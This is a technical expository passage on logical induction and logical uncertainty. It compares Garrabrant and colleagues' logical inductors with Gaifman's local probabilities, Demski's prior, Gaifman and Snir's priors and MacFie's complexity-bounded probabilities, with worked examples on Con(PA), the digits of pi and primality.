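A similar family gives a bound that depends on how simple a sentence is. Let κ(φ), the prefix complexity of φ, be the smallest number of bits that a fixed universal computer has to read before it prints φ. The numbers 2^−κ(φ), summed over all sentences, come to at most 1. Each trader can therefore spend up to 2^−κ(φ) dollars on each sentence φ and still risk no more than a dollar. The resulting theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the Occam bounds, states that for some constant C > 0:

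- P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^−κ(φ) if PA doesn't refute φ;
- P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^−κ(φ) if PA doesn't prove φ.

These bounds are very loose. If the shortest input that prints Con(PA) had 1,000 bits, they would guarantee only that P_∞(Con(PA)) is at most 1 − C × 2^−1000. The limiting probability must be below 1, but the gap could be far too small to affect any decision. The gap could also be large, since none of these theorems guarantees that the limiting probability is high.

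### The universal semimeasure

P_∞ can also predict observations. Suppose we add Gaifman and Snir's coin predicate H to the language of PA, with no axioms about how the tosses land. (Garrabrant and colleagues use a list of new atomic sentences instead, which is equivalent.) Each finite record of heads and tails then has a limiting price, and we can compare these prices with the universal semimeasure, the standard tool of Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

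A semimeasure m assigns each finite record σ of coin tosses a number m(σ) ≥ 0. The empty record gets at most 1, and the two ways of extending σ by one toss together get at most m(σ). For a probability measure, both bounds are equalities. A machine can approximate m from below if it can produce, for each σ, an increasing sequence of fractions that converges to m(σ). A universal semimeasure M is one that a machine can approximate from below and that dominates all the others of this kind: for every such m there is a constant c > 0 with M(σ) ≥ c × m(σ) for all σ.

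The prior Demski started from is an example. M(σ) is the probability that a universal computer running on random bits produces output that begins with σ. Some runs stop printing after a while, so these probabilities can add up to less than 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_∞ dominates M, meaning that for some constant C > 0, P_∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ) for every record σ. M does not dominate P_∞, and the reason involves two sets of programs. A0 contains the programs that halt on input 0 with output 0, and A1 contains those that halt on input 0 with output 1. A sequence of tosses separates the two sets if toss i lands heads whenever program i is in A1 and tails whenever it is in A0. The other tosses can land either way.

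A machine can list these requirements by running all programs in parallel. They are consistent with PA, so by uniform non-dogmatism P_∞ gives the set of separating sequences a positive probability. M gives that set probability 0, because otherwise one could fix finitely many starting records on which nearly all of M's weight lies on separating sequences, and then take a weighted majority vote on each further toss. A machine could compute a separating sequence by carrying out this vote, but a standard diagonal argument shows that no computable sequence separates A0 from A1.

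Like the separating sequences, the completions of PA have probability 0 under M, so the probabilities of longer and longer conjunctions of PA's axioms tend to 0. Conditioning M on one more axiom each day therefore can't give sensible beliefs about arithmetic. By contrast, conditioning a logical inductor's prices on day n on the first n sentences of an efficiently computable list that is consistent with the theory gives a logical inductor over the theory with the whole list added. One could even start with no axioms and condition on those of PA.

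### Con(PA) and the Gaifman condition

For each n, PA proves "no number below n codes a proof of 0 = 1", so P_∞ gives each of these sentences probability 1. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA doesn't prove Con(PA), so by non-dogmatism P_∞(Con(PA)) is less than 1. The Gaifman condition requires P_∞(Con(PA)) to equal the limit of the probabilities of these sentences, which is 1, so P_∞ violates it. Checking more instances can't remove the difference, because P_∞ already gives every instance probability 1.

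The twin prime conjecture may be another example. If it is true, PA proves "there is a twin pair above n" for each numeral n, since a calculation can verify the next pair. Each of these instances then has limiting probability 1, but the conjecture itself has a limiting probability below 1 unless PA proves it. If the conjecture is false, its limiting probability is still positive unless PA refutes it.

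If P_∞(Con(PA)) is 0.9, the remaining 0.1 lies on completions of PA that contain not-Con(PA), and these hold only in non-standard models.

P_∞ assigns all its weight to completions that hold only in non-standard models. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from a small change to the earlier proof that no coherent, limit-computable P assigns probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. Let B_n be the conjunction of the first n true Π1 sentences in some list of all such sentences, and let w be the limit of P_∞(B_n), which is the probability that all true Π1 sentences hold. Suppose w were positive.

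Let n be large enough that w is more than 0.9 × P_∞(B_n). Conditioning P_∞ on B_n gives P′, which is still limit-computable and coherent over PA, and which gives every true Π1 sentence a probability above 0.9. The earlier proof, applied to P′, produces a self-referential sentence E that either follows from a true Π1 sentence or contradicts one. In the first case, P′(E) is at most 0.6 but would have to be above 0.9. In the second, P′(E) is above 0.4 but would have to be below 0.1.

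Both cases are impossible, so w = 0. With probability 1, a completion drawn from P_∞ contains the negation of some true Π1 sentence. This negation falsely claims that some endless search succeeds. The same argument applies to Demski's prior. His process keeps drawing sentences forever, and eventually it draws a false claim of this kind that the sentences it has kept so far cannot refute.

This is compatible with uniform non-dogmatism because that theorem covers only lists that a machine can produce, and no machine can list exactly the true Π1 sentences.

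### Consistency up to a computable bound

A logical inductor does not become certain about Con(PA) in the limit, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem about bounded searches for a contradiction. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the sentence "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols" converges to 1 as n grows.

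For example, f(n) could be a tower of n twos, 2^2^...^2. For n = 5 this number has 19,729 digits. The sentence is short because it describes f(n) by a formula instead of writing out the numeral. It is a theorem of PA, but the obvious proof goes through every string of up to f(n) symbols, so the inductor may not receive a proof until long after day n. If the price still kept dropping below 0.90, the trader that holds one unsettled share at a time could exploit the inductor.

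The same is true for theories stronger than PA. For example, if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent, then the probability that an inductor over PA assigns to "ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" converges to 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these two theorems are unimpressive by themselves, since an algorithm that assumes every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction would satisfy both. By contrast, for any efficiently computable sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" converges to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to have been found by then.

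*Logical Induction* proves a similar result about programs. If a program never halts but PA can't prove this, P_∞ gives "the program halts" a positive probability. For every computable f, however, the price on day n of "the program halts within f(n) steps" converges to 0, so the probability that remains in the limit is for halting after more than f(n) steps.

### The sentence about truth gets a positive probability

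Gaifman and Snir's first obstacle was the sentence τ. It describes a coin whose toss n lands heads exactly when n codes a true sentence of arithmetic, and every definable prior in their framework gives it probability 0. *Logical Induction* doesn't discuss τ, but its non-dogmatism theorem implies that P_∞(τ) > 0, because PA doesn't refute τ. The standard natural numbers, together with such a coin, form a model of PA in which τ is true.

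Gaifman and Snir argued that if a prior gave τ a positive probability, one could define arithmetical truth from it. Two steps lead to that conclusion:

1. Given τ, the toss for φ lands heads if and only if φ is true. The probability of "τ, and the toss for φ lands heads" is therefore the probability of "τ and φ".
2. An arithmetical sentence has the same truth value in every world. The probability of "τ and φ" is therefore that of τ if φ is true, and 0 if φ is false.

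The first step still works for P_∞. For each arithmetical φ, PA and τ together prove "the toss for φ lands heads if and only if φ". The proof is by induction on the structure of formulas.

The second step fails, because P_∞ doesn't give arithmetical sentences their truth values. Take the sentence Con(PA + τ), which is true but which PA and τ together don't prove. "τ, and not-Con(PA + τ)" is then consistent with PA and has a positive probability under P_∞. By the first step, so does "τ, and the toss for not-Con(PA + τ) lands heads". Anyone who tried to read off truth from positive probabilities would count this false sentence as true. (Con(PA) is a less reliable example. If the induction axioms also cover formulas that contain H, then PA and τ together prove that all theorems of PA are true, and so they prove Con(PA).)

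In Gaifman and Snir's framework, τ is true in exactly one world, whereas P_∞ spreads the probability of τ over many completions, which agree that the coin reports the truth but disagree about what is true. The actual sequence of truth values still has probability 0 under P_∞, as in their framework, even though τ has positive probability. If the sequence had positive probability, then after some finite initial segment, more than two thirds of the remaining probability would lie on it. A machine could then guess each later truth value by following the more probable result, and its guesses would eventually settle on the correct value. Arithmetical truth would therefore be limit-computable, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

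A logical inductor's limit can give τ a positive probability because it drops the Gaifman condition, not because it comes from a market. Demski's prior gives τ a positive probability for the same reason. Admitting non-standard models isn't enough by itself. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows that the Gaifman condition alone still causes problems for arithmetically definable priors when every model of PA counts as possible.

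### The diagonal sequence keeps probability 0

The second obstacle was the sequence that Gaifman and Snir construct from a prior by always choosing a result that the prior doesn't favour. Their construction needs only the probabilities of finite records and a way to approximate them, so it also works for P_∞, which is additive and limit-computable. The resulting sequence is limit-computable too. By non-dogmatism, every finite record has positive probability, so the construction can always continue.

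With k = 4 in the rule, each toss in the sequence has a conditional probability below 3/4, given the tosses before it. The probability of the first m tosses is therefore below (3/4)^m and tends to 0 as m grows. The sequence can't be computable, because for any computable sequence, uniform non-dogmatism keeps the probability of the first m tosses above some fixed ε for every m.

This seems to conflict with non-dogmatism. Some arithmetical formula λ defines the sequence. Let D be the sentence "for all v, H(v) if and only if λ(v)". D is consistent with PA, so P_∞(D) > 0. In Gaifman and Snir's framework, D implies every finite record of the sequence, so its probability would have to be 0.

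The conflict disappears because PA doesn't decide every λ(n). If λ were a suitable formula for a computable sequence, PA would prove or refute λ(n) for each n, and D would imply every record. But the diagonal sequence is only limit-computable, so some completions of PA contain D together with wrong values of λ. Conditional on D, the tosses follow the formula with probability 1. They still follow the actual diagonal sequence with probability 0, because P_∞ assigns "D, and the first m tosses match the sequence" a probability below (3/4)^m for every m.

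If one of Gaifman and Snir's definable priors gives probability 0 only to sentences to which another also gives 0, the same holds for sets of worlds. This implication fails for P_∞. P_∞ gives probability 0 only to sentences that PA refutes, and all their priors give those sentences probability 0 too, so none of their priors is less dogmatic than P_∞ about sentences. But a limit-computable prior that is certain of P_∞'s diagonal sequence gives positive probability to a set of worlds to which P_∞ gives 0.

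Gaifman and Snir's limit-computable mixture of all computable priors has the same level of complexity as P_∞. A set of sequences has probability 0 under the mixture only if it has probability 0 under every computable prior. The same is true of P_∞, because it dominates M, and M dominates every computable prior. But P_∞ gives positive probability to a Π1 sentence that has probability 0 under the mixture. This sentence describes the set of separating sequences, which has probability 0 under every computable prior, by the majority vote described earlier, and therefore under the mixture. Gaifman and Snir's other limit-computable prior from 1982, which they built specially for Π1 sentences, also gives the sentence positive probability.

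| | Mixture of all computable priors | P_∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Values for finite records of tosses | limit-computable | limit-computable |
| Values for all sentences | not definable in arithmetic | limit-computable |
| Con(PA) | 1 | strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Any computable sequence of tosses | positive | positive |
| "The tosses separate A0 from A1" | 0 | positive |
| τ | 0 | positive |
| Its own diagonal sequence | 0 | 0 |

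### Modesty about the numbers, or a failure to learn?

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the positive probability of not-Con(PA) as reasonable caution. The theorems the inductor receives are never evidence against non-standard numbers, so its prices don't rule them out. This caution is also useful because it lets someone condition on any sentence consistent with PA. They liken the inductor to a human philosopher who has no doubts about any particular search for a contradiction but becomes evasive when asked whether PA is consistent in general.

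"Logical Induction" considers the objection that its theorem about bounded consistency concerns computations that search for contradictions, not the consistency of PA, and accepts it. But someone who takes the quantifiers to range over only the ordinary natural numbers can reply that Con(PA) states only that every such search fails. Once she grants this for every length of search, she has no reason left to doubt Con(PA). The limiting probability of Con(PA) stays below 1 because first-order sentences can't specify that the quantifiers range over the ordinary numbers and nothing else.

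A theory has to go beyond first-order logic to single out the ordinary numbers. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) describes a strengthened version of PA, called PA_∞, that holds in a probability model exactly when almost every world in the model is a copy of the ordinary numbers. PA_∞ proves every true sentence of arithmetic, so no machine can list all its theorems, and no deductive process could supply them to an inductor. By contrast, P_∞ gives probability 0 to the completion that is true of the ordinary numbers.

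Any P that is coherent over PA and limit-computable gives the true Π1 sentences a joint probability of 0, however its values are obtained, so this result is not specific to logical inductors. The situation is similar to that of an author who believes each sentence in a book but expects a mistake somewhere, except that here every sentence is true.

But "modesty" is too generous a word for the doubt about Con(PA), because a modest person's doubt would respond to reasons, such as Gentzen's proof or the long failure to find a contradiction. Non-dogmatism guarantees some doubt whatever the reasons are, and the theorems barely constrain how much. People usually accept PA because they think its axioms are true of the natural numbers, which is already a reason to accept Con(PA). A logical inductor over PA can't become certain of Con(PA) on that ground unless someone adds it as an axiom, and then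 the same doubt arises about the consistency of the enlarged theory. The modest reading suits the twin prime conjecture better, because nobody knows whether it is true.

Doubt about Con(PA) does more harm on some questions than on others. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) gives a case where it spreads to an inductor's beliefs about itself. He adds a clause to the standard algorithm that permanently sets all prices to 0 if the theorems ever turn out to be inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the clause never takes effect, but it allows PA to prove that the limiting prices exist. PA also proves that the limiting price of 0 = 0 is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The price of 0 = 0 converges to 1, but the inductor's expected value for that limiting price converges to P_∞(Con(PA)). If P_∞(Con(PA)) is 0.9, the inductor eventually prices 0 = 0 near 1 but expects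 the limiting price to be about 0.9.

A commenter under the post sketched an argument that nothing similar happens at times that a machine can compute. Conditioning on Con(PA) would then barely change the inductor's expectations about its own prices at those times, because if a true assumption improved those forecasts, an efficient trader could already have profited. Garrabrant asked whether some logical inductor over PA has accurate expectations about its limit as well. The same commenter proposed a construction that switches to an arbitrary consistent theory if PA ever yields a contradiction, but later marked a step of the proof as false.

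## Probabilities before a proof is found: local coherence and market prices compared

A reasoner whose probabilities become coherent in the limit can still hold absurd ones on any given day. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program, prg, that maps numbers to numbers. We can tell without running prg that "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" can't both be true. But a reasoner could give both sentences probability 1 until the program finishes, then switch to the correct values, and still be coherent in the limit.

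A probability for a program's output is useful only before someone has run the program. Gaifman designed his local probabilities for that period. The trading criterion also has consequences for it, but of a very different kind.

### Inductive coherence

Demski's 2012 approximation was meant to give probability 1 at stage n to every theorem with a proof of at most about n symbols. This requirement doesn't exclude the example, because the proof that settles prg(7) may be much longer than n symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues made this objection in *Inductive Coherence*, earlier in 2016, and proposed a stronger requirement.

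They call a list of sentences φ1, φ2, φ3, ... quickly computable if a program can print its first n sentences in time polynomial in n. Let M_n(φ) be a machine's guess at the probability of φ at stage n. The machine is inductively coherent over PA if it meets three conditions:

1. M_n(0 = 1) tends to 0.
2. M_n(φ_n) converges for every quickly computable list in which PA proves that each sentence implies the next.
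3. M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) tends to 1 for any three quickly computable lists such that, for each n, PA proves that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true.

Coherence in the limit keeps the sentence fixed while n grows, so the machine can wait for a proof. Here each stage n has its own sentence φ_n. If the shortest proof of φ_n has 2^n symbols, the machine must have a good guess for φ_n at stage n, long before it could find that proof.

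The third condition implies that M_n(φ_n) tends to 1 if every φ_n is a theorem, because exactly one of φ_n, "0 = 1" and "0 = 1" is then true. It also implies that the difference between M_n(φ_n) and M_n(ψ_n) tends to 0 if PA proves each φ_n equivalent to ψ_n. In that case, φ_n and ψ_n each form such a triple with not-φ_n and "0 = 1", and subtracting one triple's sum from the other's gives the result.

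The second condition is needed for lists of mutually exclusive sentences φ_1, φ_2, ..., such as "the last pair of twin primes starts at n" for n = 1, 2, 3, ... Let ψ_n be the disjunction of the first n sentences. Each ψ_n implies the next, so M_n(ψ_n) converges to some p, and M_n(not-ψ_n) converges to 1 − p. Exactly one of ψ_(n−1), φ_n and not-ψ_n is true, so the values M_n assigns to these three tend to sum to 1. The first and third values tend to p and 1 − p, so M_n(φ_n) tends to 0.

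A list may also repeat one sentence forever, which is why inductive coherence implies coherence in the limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues meet the three conditions with a variant of Demski's process. At stage n, a machine draws 2^n random programs, runs each for 2^n steps and reads each program's output as a list of sentences. It accepts each list unless it finds a contradiction with the axioms and the lists it has already accepted, using proofs of up to 2^n symbols. M_n(φ) is the probability that the machine accepts φ.

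Suppose a program w prints a list of theorems. As n grows, the random draws almost certainly include w. Once the machine can detect and discard the false lists drawn before w, it accepts everything w has printed, including theorems whose proofs have not yet been found. The calculation is infeasible in practice, because the random programs at stage n take up 4^n bits. At stage 3, there are already 2^64 possibilities to go through.

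Garrabrant and colleagues also see no reason to expect an inductively coherent machine to give probability 10% to "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7". All three conditions of inductive coherence concern what PA proves about a list, and PA doesn't prove anything of the form "one in ten of these is true, and you can't tell which".

### Theorems ahead of their proofs

Logical inductors satisfy all three conditions. The result for lists of theorems is called provability induction. If an efficient program lists theorems φ1, φ2, φ3, ..., then the price P_n(φ_n) tends to 1. If the program instead lists sentences that PA refutes, the price tends to 0.

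Suppose prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove the general statement. PA still proves each sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", because the record of the run is a proof. Even if the run for input n takes 2^n days, the inductor must give the nth sentence a probability close to 1 on day n, for all large enough n. Otherwise the trader that holds one unsettled share at a time could exploit the inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the program that lists the sentences to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs, and the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of them to start trusting the rest.

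The price of φ_n can be close to 1 well before day n. The list φ1, φ4, φ9, φ16, ... is also efficiently computable, so the price of sentence number n² on day n tends to 1 too. The same holds for any other polynomial in place of n². A further theorem ensures that, for large n, the price of φ_n stays close to 1 on every day after day n.

The theorem guarantees that for every ε > 0 there is a day N such that P_n(φ_n) is above 1 − ε for all n > N. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as learning "in a timely manner", but point out that nothing restricts the size of N. The theorem gives no information about any sentence before N in the list.

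### Alternatives that exclude one another

Only one of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" is a theorem for each n, and it may be hard to tell which, so provability induction doesn't apply to them separately. Another theorem constrains the sum of their prices. If PA proves for each n that exactly one of k sentences is true, and efficient programs list the sentences, then the sum of their prices on day n tends to 1. If the sum kept rising above 1.05, a trader could sell one share of each, wait until exactly one of them was true in every plausible world, and keep at least 5 cents.

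The same holds for any linear inequality between truth values that an efficient program can list. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about 3, even if the inductor cannot identify which three. If "helper(n) gives an error" always implies "prg(n) = 0", the second price eventually stays about as high as the first or higher. Information about one program can then affect the prices of claims about another before either has finished running.

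This kind of constraint was needed in the opening example, but it doesn't rule out the example itself. The theorem is about the sentences for prg(n) on day n as n grows, and 7 is only one value of n. An inductor can price both "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" at a dollar until the run ends, as long as it makes mistakes this large for only finitely many inputs.

### One digit in ten

Logical inductors also learn frequencies, which inductive coherence didn't guarantee. The theorem needs a definition of sentences that look random to an efficient observer. A weighting gives each n a number w_n from 0 to 1, and these numbers add up to infinity. It selects infinitely many sentences, some perhaps only in part. Let t_n be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. A list of sentences that PA decides is pseudorandom with frequency p if

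(w_1 t_1 + ... + w_n t_n) / (w_1 + ... + w_n) tends to p

for every weighting that an efficient program can specify, including weightings that depend continuously on the prices so far. So no efficient method can pick out a selection in which more than a share p of the sentences are true, or fewer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price P_n(φ_n) then tends to p. If p is 0.1 and the price kept rising above 0.15, a trader could sell on those days. For every hundred shares, it would receive at least 15 dollars and pay out about 10.

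The best-known example from *Logical Induction* is that an inductor learns to give "the nth digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 10%, provided that late digits are hard to predict. The nth digit doesn't meet this condition, because a program can compute it in time polynomial in n. An efficient program can therefore list which of these sentences are true and which are false, and provability induction makes their prices tend to 1 or 0 accordingly, not to 10%. The example in the body of the paper instead uses the digit in position Ack(n, n). Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(3, 3) is 61 but Ack(4, 4) is roughly 2^2^2^65536, far beyond the position of any digit that known methods can compute.

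For these digits, the 10% depends on an unproved assumption. Mathematicians can't yet show that a tenth of π's digits are sevens, let alone that no efficient method of selecting digits would pick out sevens more often.

In some unpredictable lists, the share of true sentences never settles. In another of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block state that the same remote digit of π is even. A sensible price is 0.50 throughout, but a reasoner with these prices looks badly calibrated on most days. If the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the next block is false, the share drops to 10% or less by the end of that block.

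A more general version of the theorem covers this case by restricting the weightings used to test the list. They can put only a limited total weight on the sentences between day n and a later day f(n), where f can grow fast enough for the answer to arrive by then. Each block then carries little weight, and the price tends to 0.50.

Calibration has a weaker guarantee. Suppose an inductor prices infinitely many sentences in an efficient list at around 0.80. If the share of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 0.80. If the share doesn't converge, it still returns to about 0.80 infinitely often.

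| Guarantee | What happens as n grows | What remains open on a named day |
|---|---|---|
| Provability induction | the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1 | the price of any particular theorem |
| Exclusive alternatives | the prices of the nth set of alternatives tend to add up to 1 | the sum for any particular set |
| Pseudorandom frequencies | the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p | the price of any particular sentence, and whether a natural list is pseudorandom |

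### Running time and the length of the wait

No general method can calculate how long the wait will be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose a program returned, for every sentence φ and every ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if PA proves φ. One could then find out whether PA proves φ by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer "yes".
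2. For ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, look for a day later than the promised one on which the price of φ is at most 1 − ε. If one turns up, answer "no".

If PA proves φ, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If PA doesn't prove φ, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1, so the second search succeeds for small enough ε. But no algorithm can decide which sentences PA proves, so the supposed program doesn't exist. The argument also applies to provability induction, because a list may contain the same theorem every day.

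The result holds for every logical inductor. It doesn't rule out useful bounds for restricted classes of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues suggest studying the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence. They don't give a running time for their algorithm, because the running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and candidate prices. They chose their definitions to make the theorems clear rather than the algorithm efficient, and they call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

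Computing a logical inductor's prices for day n must also take more than polynomial time in n. If a program could compute them in polynomial time, an efficient trader could run it on the sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.50, learn whether the sentence is true, and buy or sell accordingly. The rule that orders must vary continuously with prices wouldn't stop the trader, because it would calculate the price itself and submit a fixed order. It would make at least 50 cents on each trade and could limit its risk by holding one unsettled share at a time.

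### Two probabilities for one large number

Let t be 2^400 − 593, the 121-digit number that passed Rabin's test. For Gaifman's reasoner, the set S contains the results of ten tests but no local proof that t is prime or composite. She can give "t is prime" a probability above 0.999, and her probabilities for the sentences in S must already be locally coherent. If S contains "t is prime", "t is composite" and the theorem that exactly one of them is true, the two probabilities must add up to 1. In the prg example, once the short proof that one run has only one output is added, she cannot give both sentences probability 1.

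The figure of 0.999 comes from Gaifman's argument about random draws, not from his conditions. Someone who ignores that argument and gives "t is prime" a probability of 0.2 is just as coherent over S, as long as she gives "t is composite" 0.8.

A logical inductor's price for "t is prime" comes from the combined trades of efficient programs, which may include programs that use the prime number theorem or run primality tests. To apply the theorems, we have to place the sentence in a list, such as "2^n − 593 is prime" for n = 10, 11, 12, ... In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a method that decides primality in time polynomial in the number of digits. An efficient program can therefore list the right answers, and the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches its truth value as n grows. This is a stronger guarantee than a probability of 0.999, but nobody knows whether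 the price is already close to the truth value by day 400, when t comes up. Changing the prices on finitely many days preserves the inductor's properties, so a price of 0.2 for t on day 400 is allowed too.

| | Gaifman's local probability | Logical inductor's price |
|---|---|---|
| What holds exactly today | additivity and all local proofs, for the sentences in S | none of the coherence conditions |
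| Source of the number | the reasoner's own statistics and judgement | the trades of all efficient programs, weighted by their place in the list and limited by their budgets |
| When a proof arrives | conditioning moves the probability to 0 or 1 at once | the price tends to 0 or 1, with no general bound on the delay |
| What prevents a value of 0.2 for t | nothing, if S doesn't settle the question | nothing on one day, but an efficient trader can exploit endless mistakes of this kind |

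The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues has one exact guarantee on day n, that its combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars. This does little to constrain a particular price, because the program that can test t for primality may not have entered the market yet, or may have almost no influence.

Even after learning, the guarantee covers only the difference between a price and the right probability, not their ratio. Let t_n be the whole-number part of 2^(2^n) × π, which soon has too many digits for any efficient primality test. About 1 in 0.69 × 2^n numbers of that size is prime, or 1 in 711 for n = 10. These frequencies shrink so quickly that presumably only finitely many of the t_n are prime, in which case the price of "t_n is prime" on day n tends to 0. But prices of 1/n also tend to 0, and on day 10 such a price would be 0.1, about seventy times too high. A gambler offered long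 odds would care about this difference. Gaifman's reasoner can get the probability right if she chooses to use the prime number theorem.

One way to combine the two approaches is to keep the day's prices, except that those for sentences in S move to the nearest locally coherent values. The prices of "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1", which each cost a dollar, would then become 50 cents. This removes the contradiction but adds no information about the program, which may well output 5. If someone makes such corrections on infinitely many days, the theorems about logical inductors no longer automatically apply to the corrected prices.

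### Fair bets on a whole class of questions

MacFie avoids both the choice of S and the infinite wait by not evaluating probabilities one sentence at a time. He objects that a program for a single sentence can have the right answer built in. For "2^67 − 1 is prime", the best program just prints 0 immediately. He therefore evaluates a method for assigning probabilities by its performance on a whole class of questions, such as the primality of every odd number of a certain size. Someone has to specify how often each question comes up and how much computing time the method may use. The best method has the best average score within that limit.

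One standard score is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the truth value (1 or 0), so lower is better. For odd numbers near a million, about 14.5% of which are prime, the averages come out like this:

| Method | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 0.250 |
| Always 0.145 | 0.124 |
| 0 if 3 divides the number, otherwise 0.217 | 0.113 |
| 0 if 3 or 5 divides the number, otherwise 0.271 | 0.105 |
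| A complete primality test | 0 |

With time for one division, the third method beats the second, and with time for two, the fourth beats the third. More computing time has the same role here as new evidence in ordinary probability. MacFie uses the average because judging a method by its worst case would make "always 1/2" the best choice for any problem that the method can't solve exactly.

Unlike Gaifman's conditions, this gives a reason to prefer 0.145 to 0.9. It applies at a finite size and not only in the limit, although MacFie also allows asymptotic comparisons. But the result depends on the class. The number 2^67 − 1 gets a probability of 0.043 if it is treated as an odd number of its size. If it is treated as one of the 19 numbers 2^p − 1 where p is a prime up to 67, it gets 9/19, or about 0.47, because nine of those numbers are prime. MacFie acknowledges that the choice of class makes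 these values partly subjective. This is a problem for Doron Zeilberger's 1993 prediction that mathematicians would one day publish papers showing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999.

MacFie considers only questions that a computation can settle, because a bet on an undecidable sentence never pays out. This excludes Con(PA). His model also gives no useful value to a single sentence on its own, such as the twin prime conjecture, even if PA decides it. He discusses a similar case from Kurt Gödel, who claimed in 1951 that the probability of a general statement about the digits of π approaches 1 as people check more digits. George Boolos asked when that probability would exceed 0.999. MacFie's model doesn't answer this, for the same two reasons.

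MacFie also describes a market in which a seller sets a price for each question in a class and a buyer chooses what to trade. He cites a result by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma that applies when both must work in polynomial time and the questions are whether some choice of truth values makes a given propositional formula true. It implies that, unless P = NP, a buyer can gain more than some fixed amount at infinitely many input lengths. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Efficient traders cannot exploit a logical inductor only because it may spend more time on its prices than any of them can spend on a strategy.
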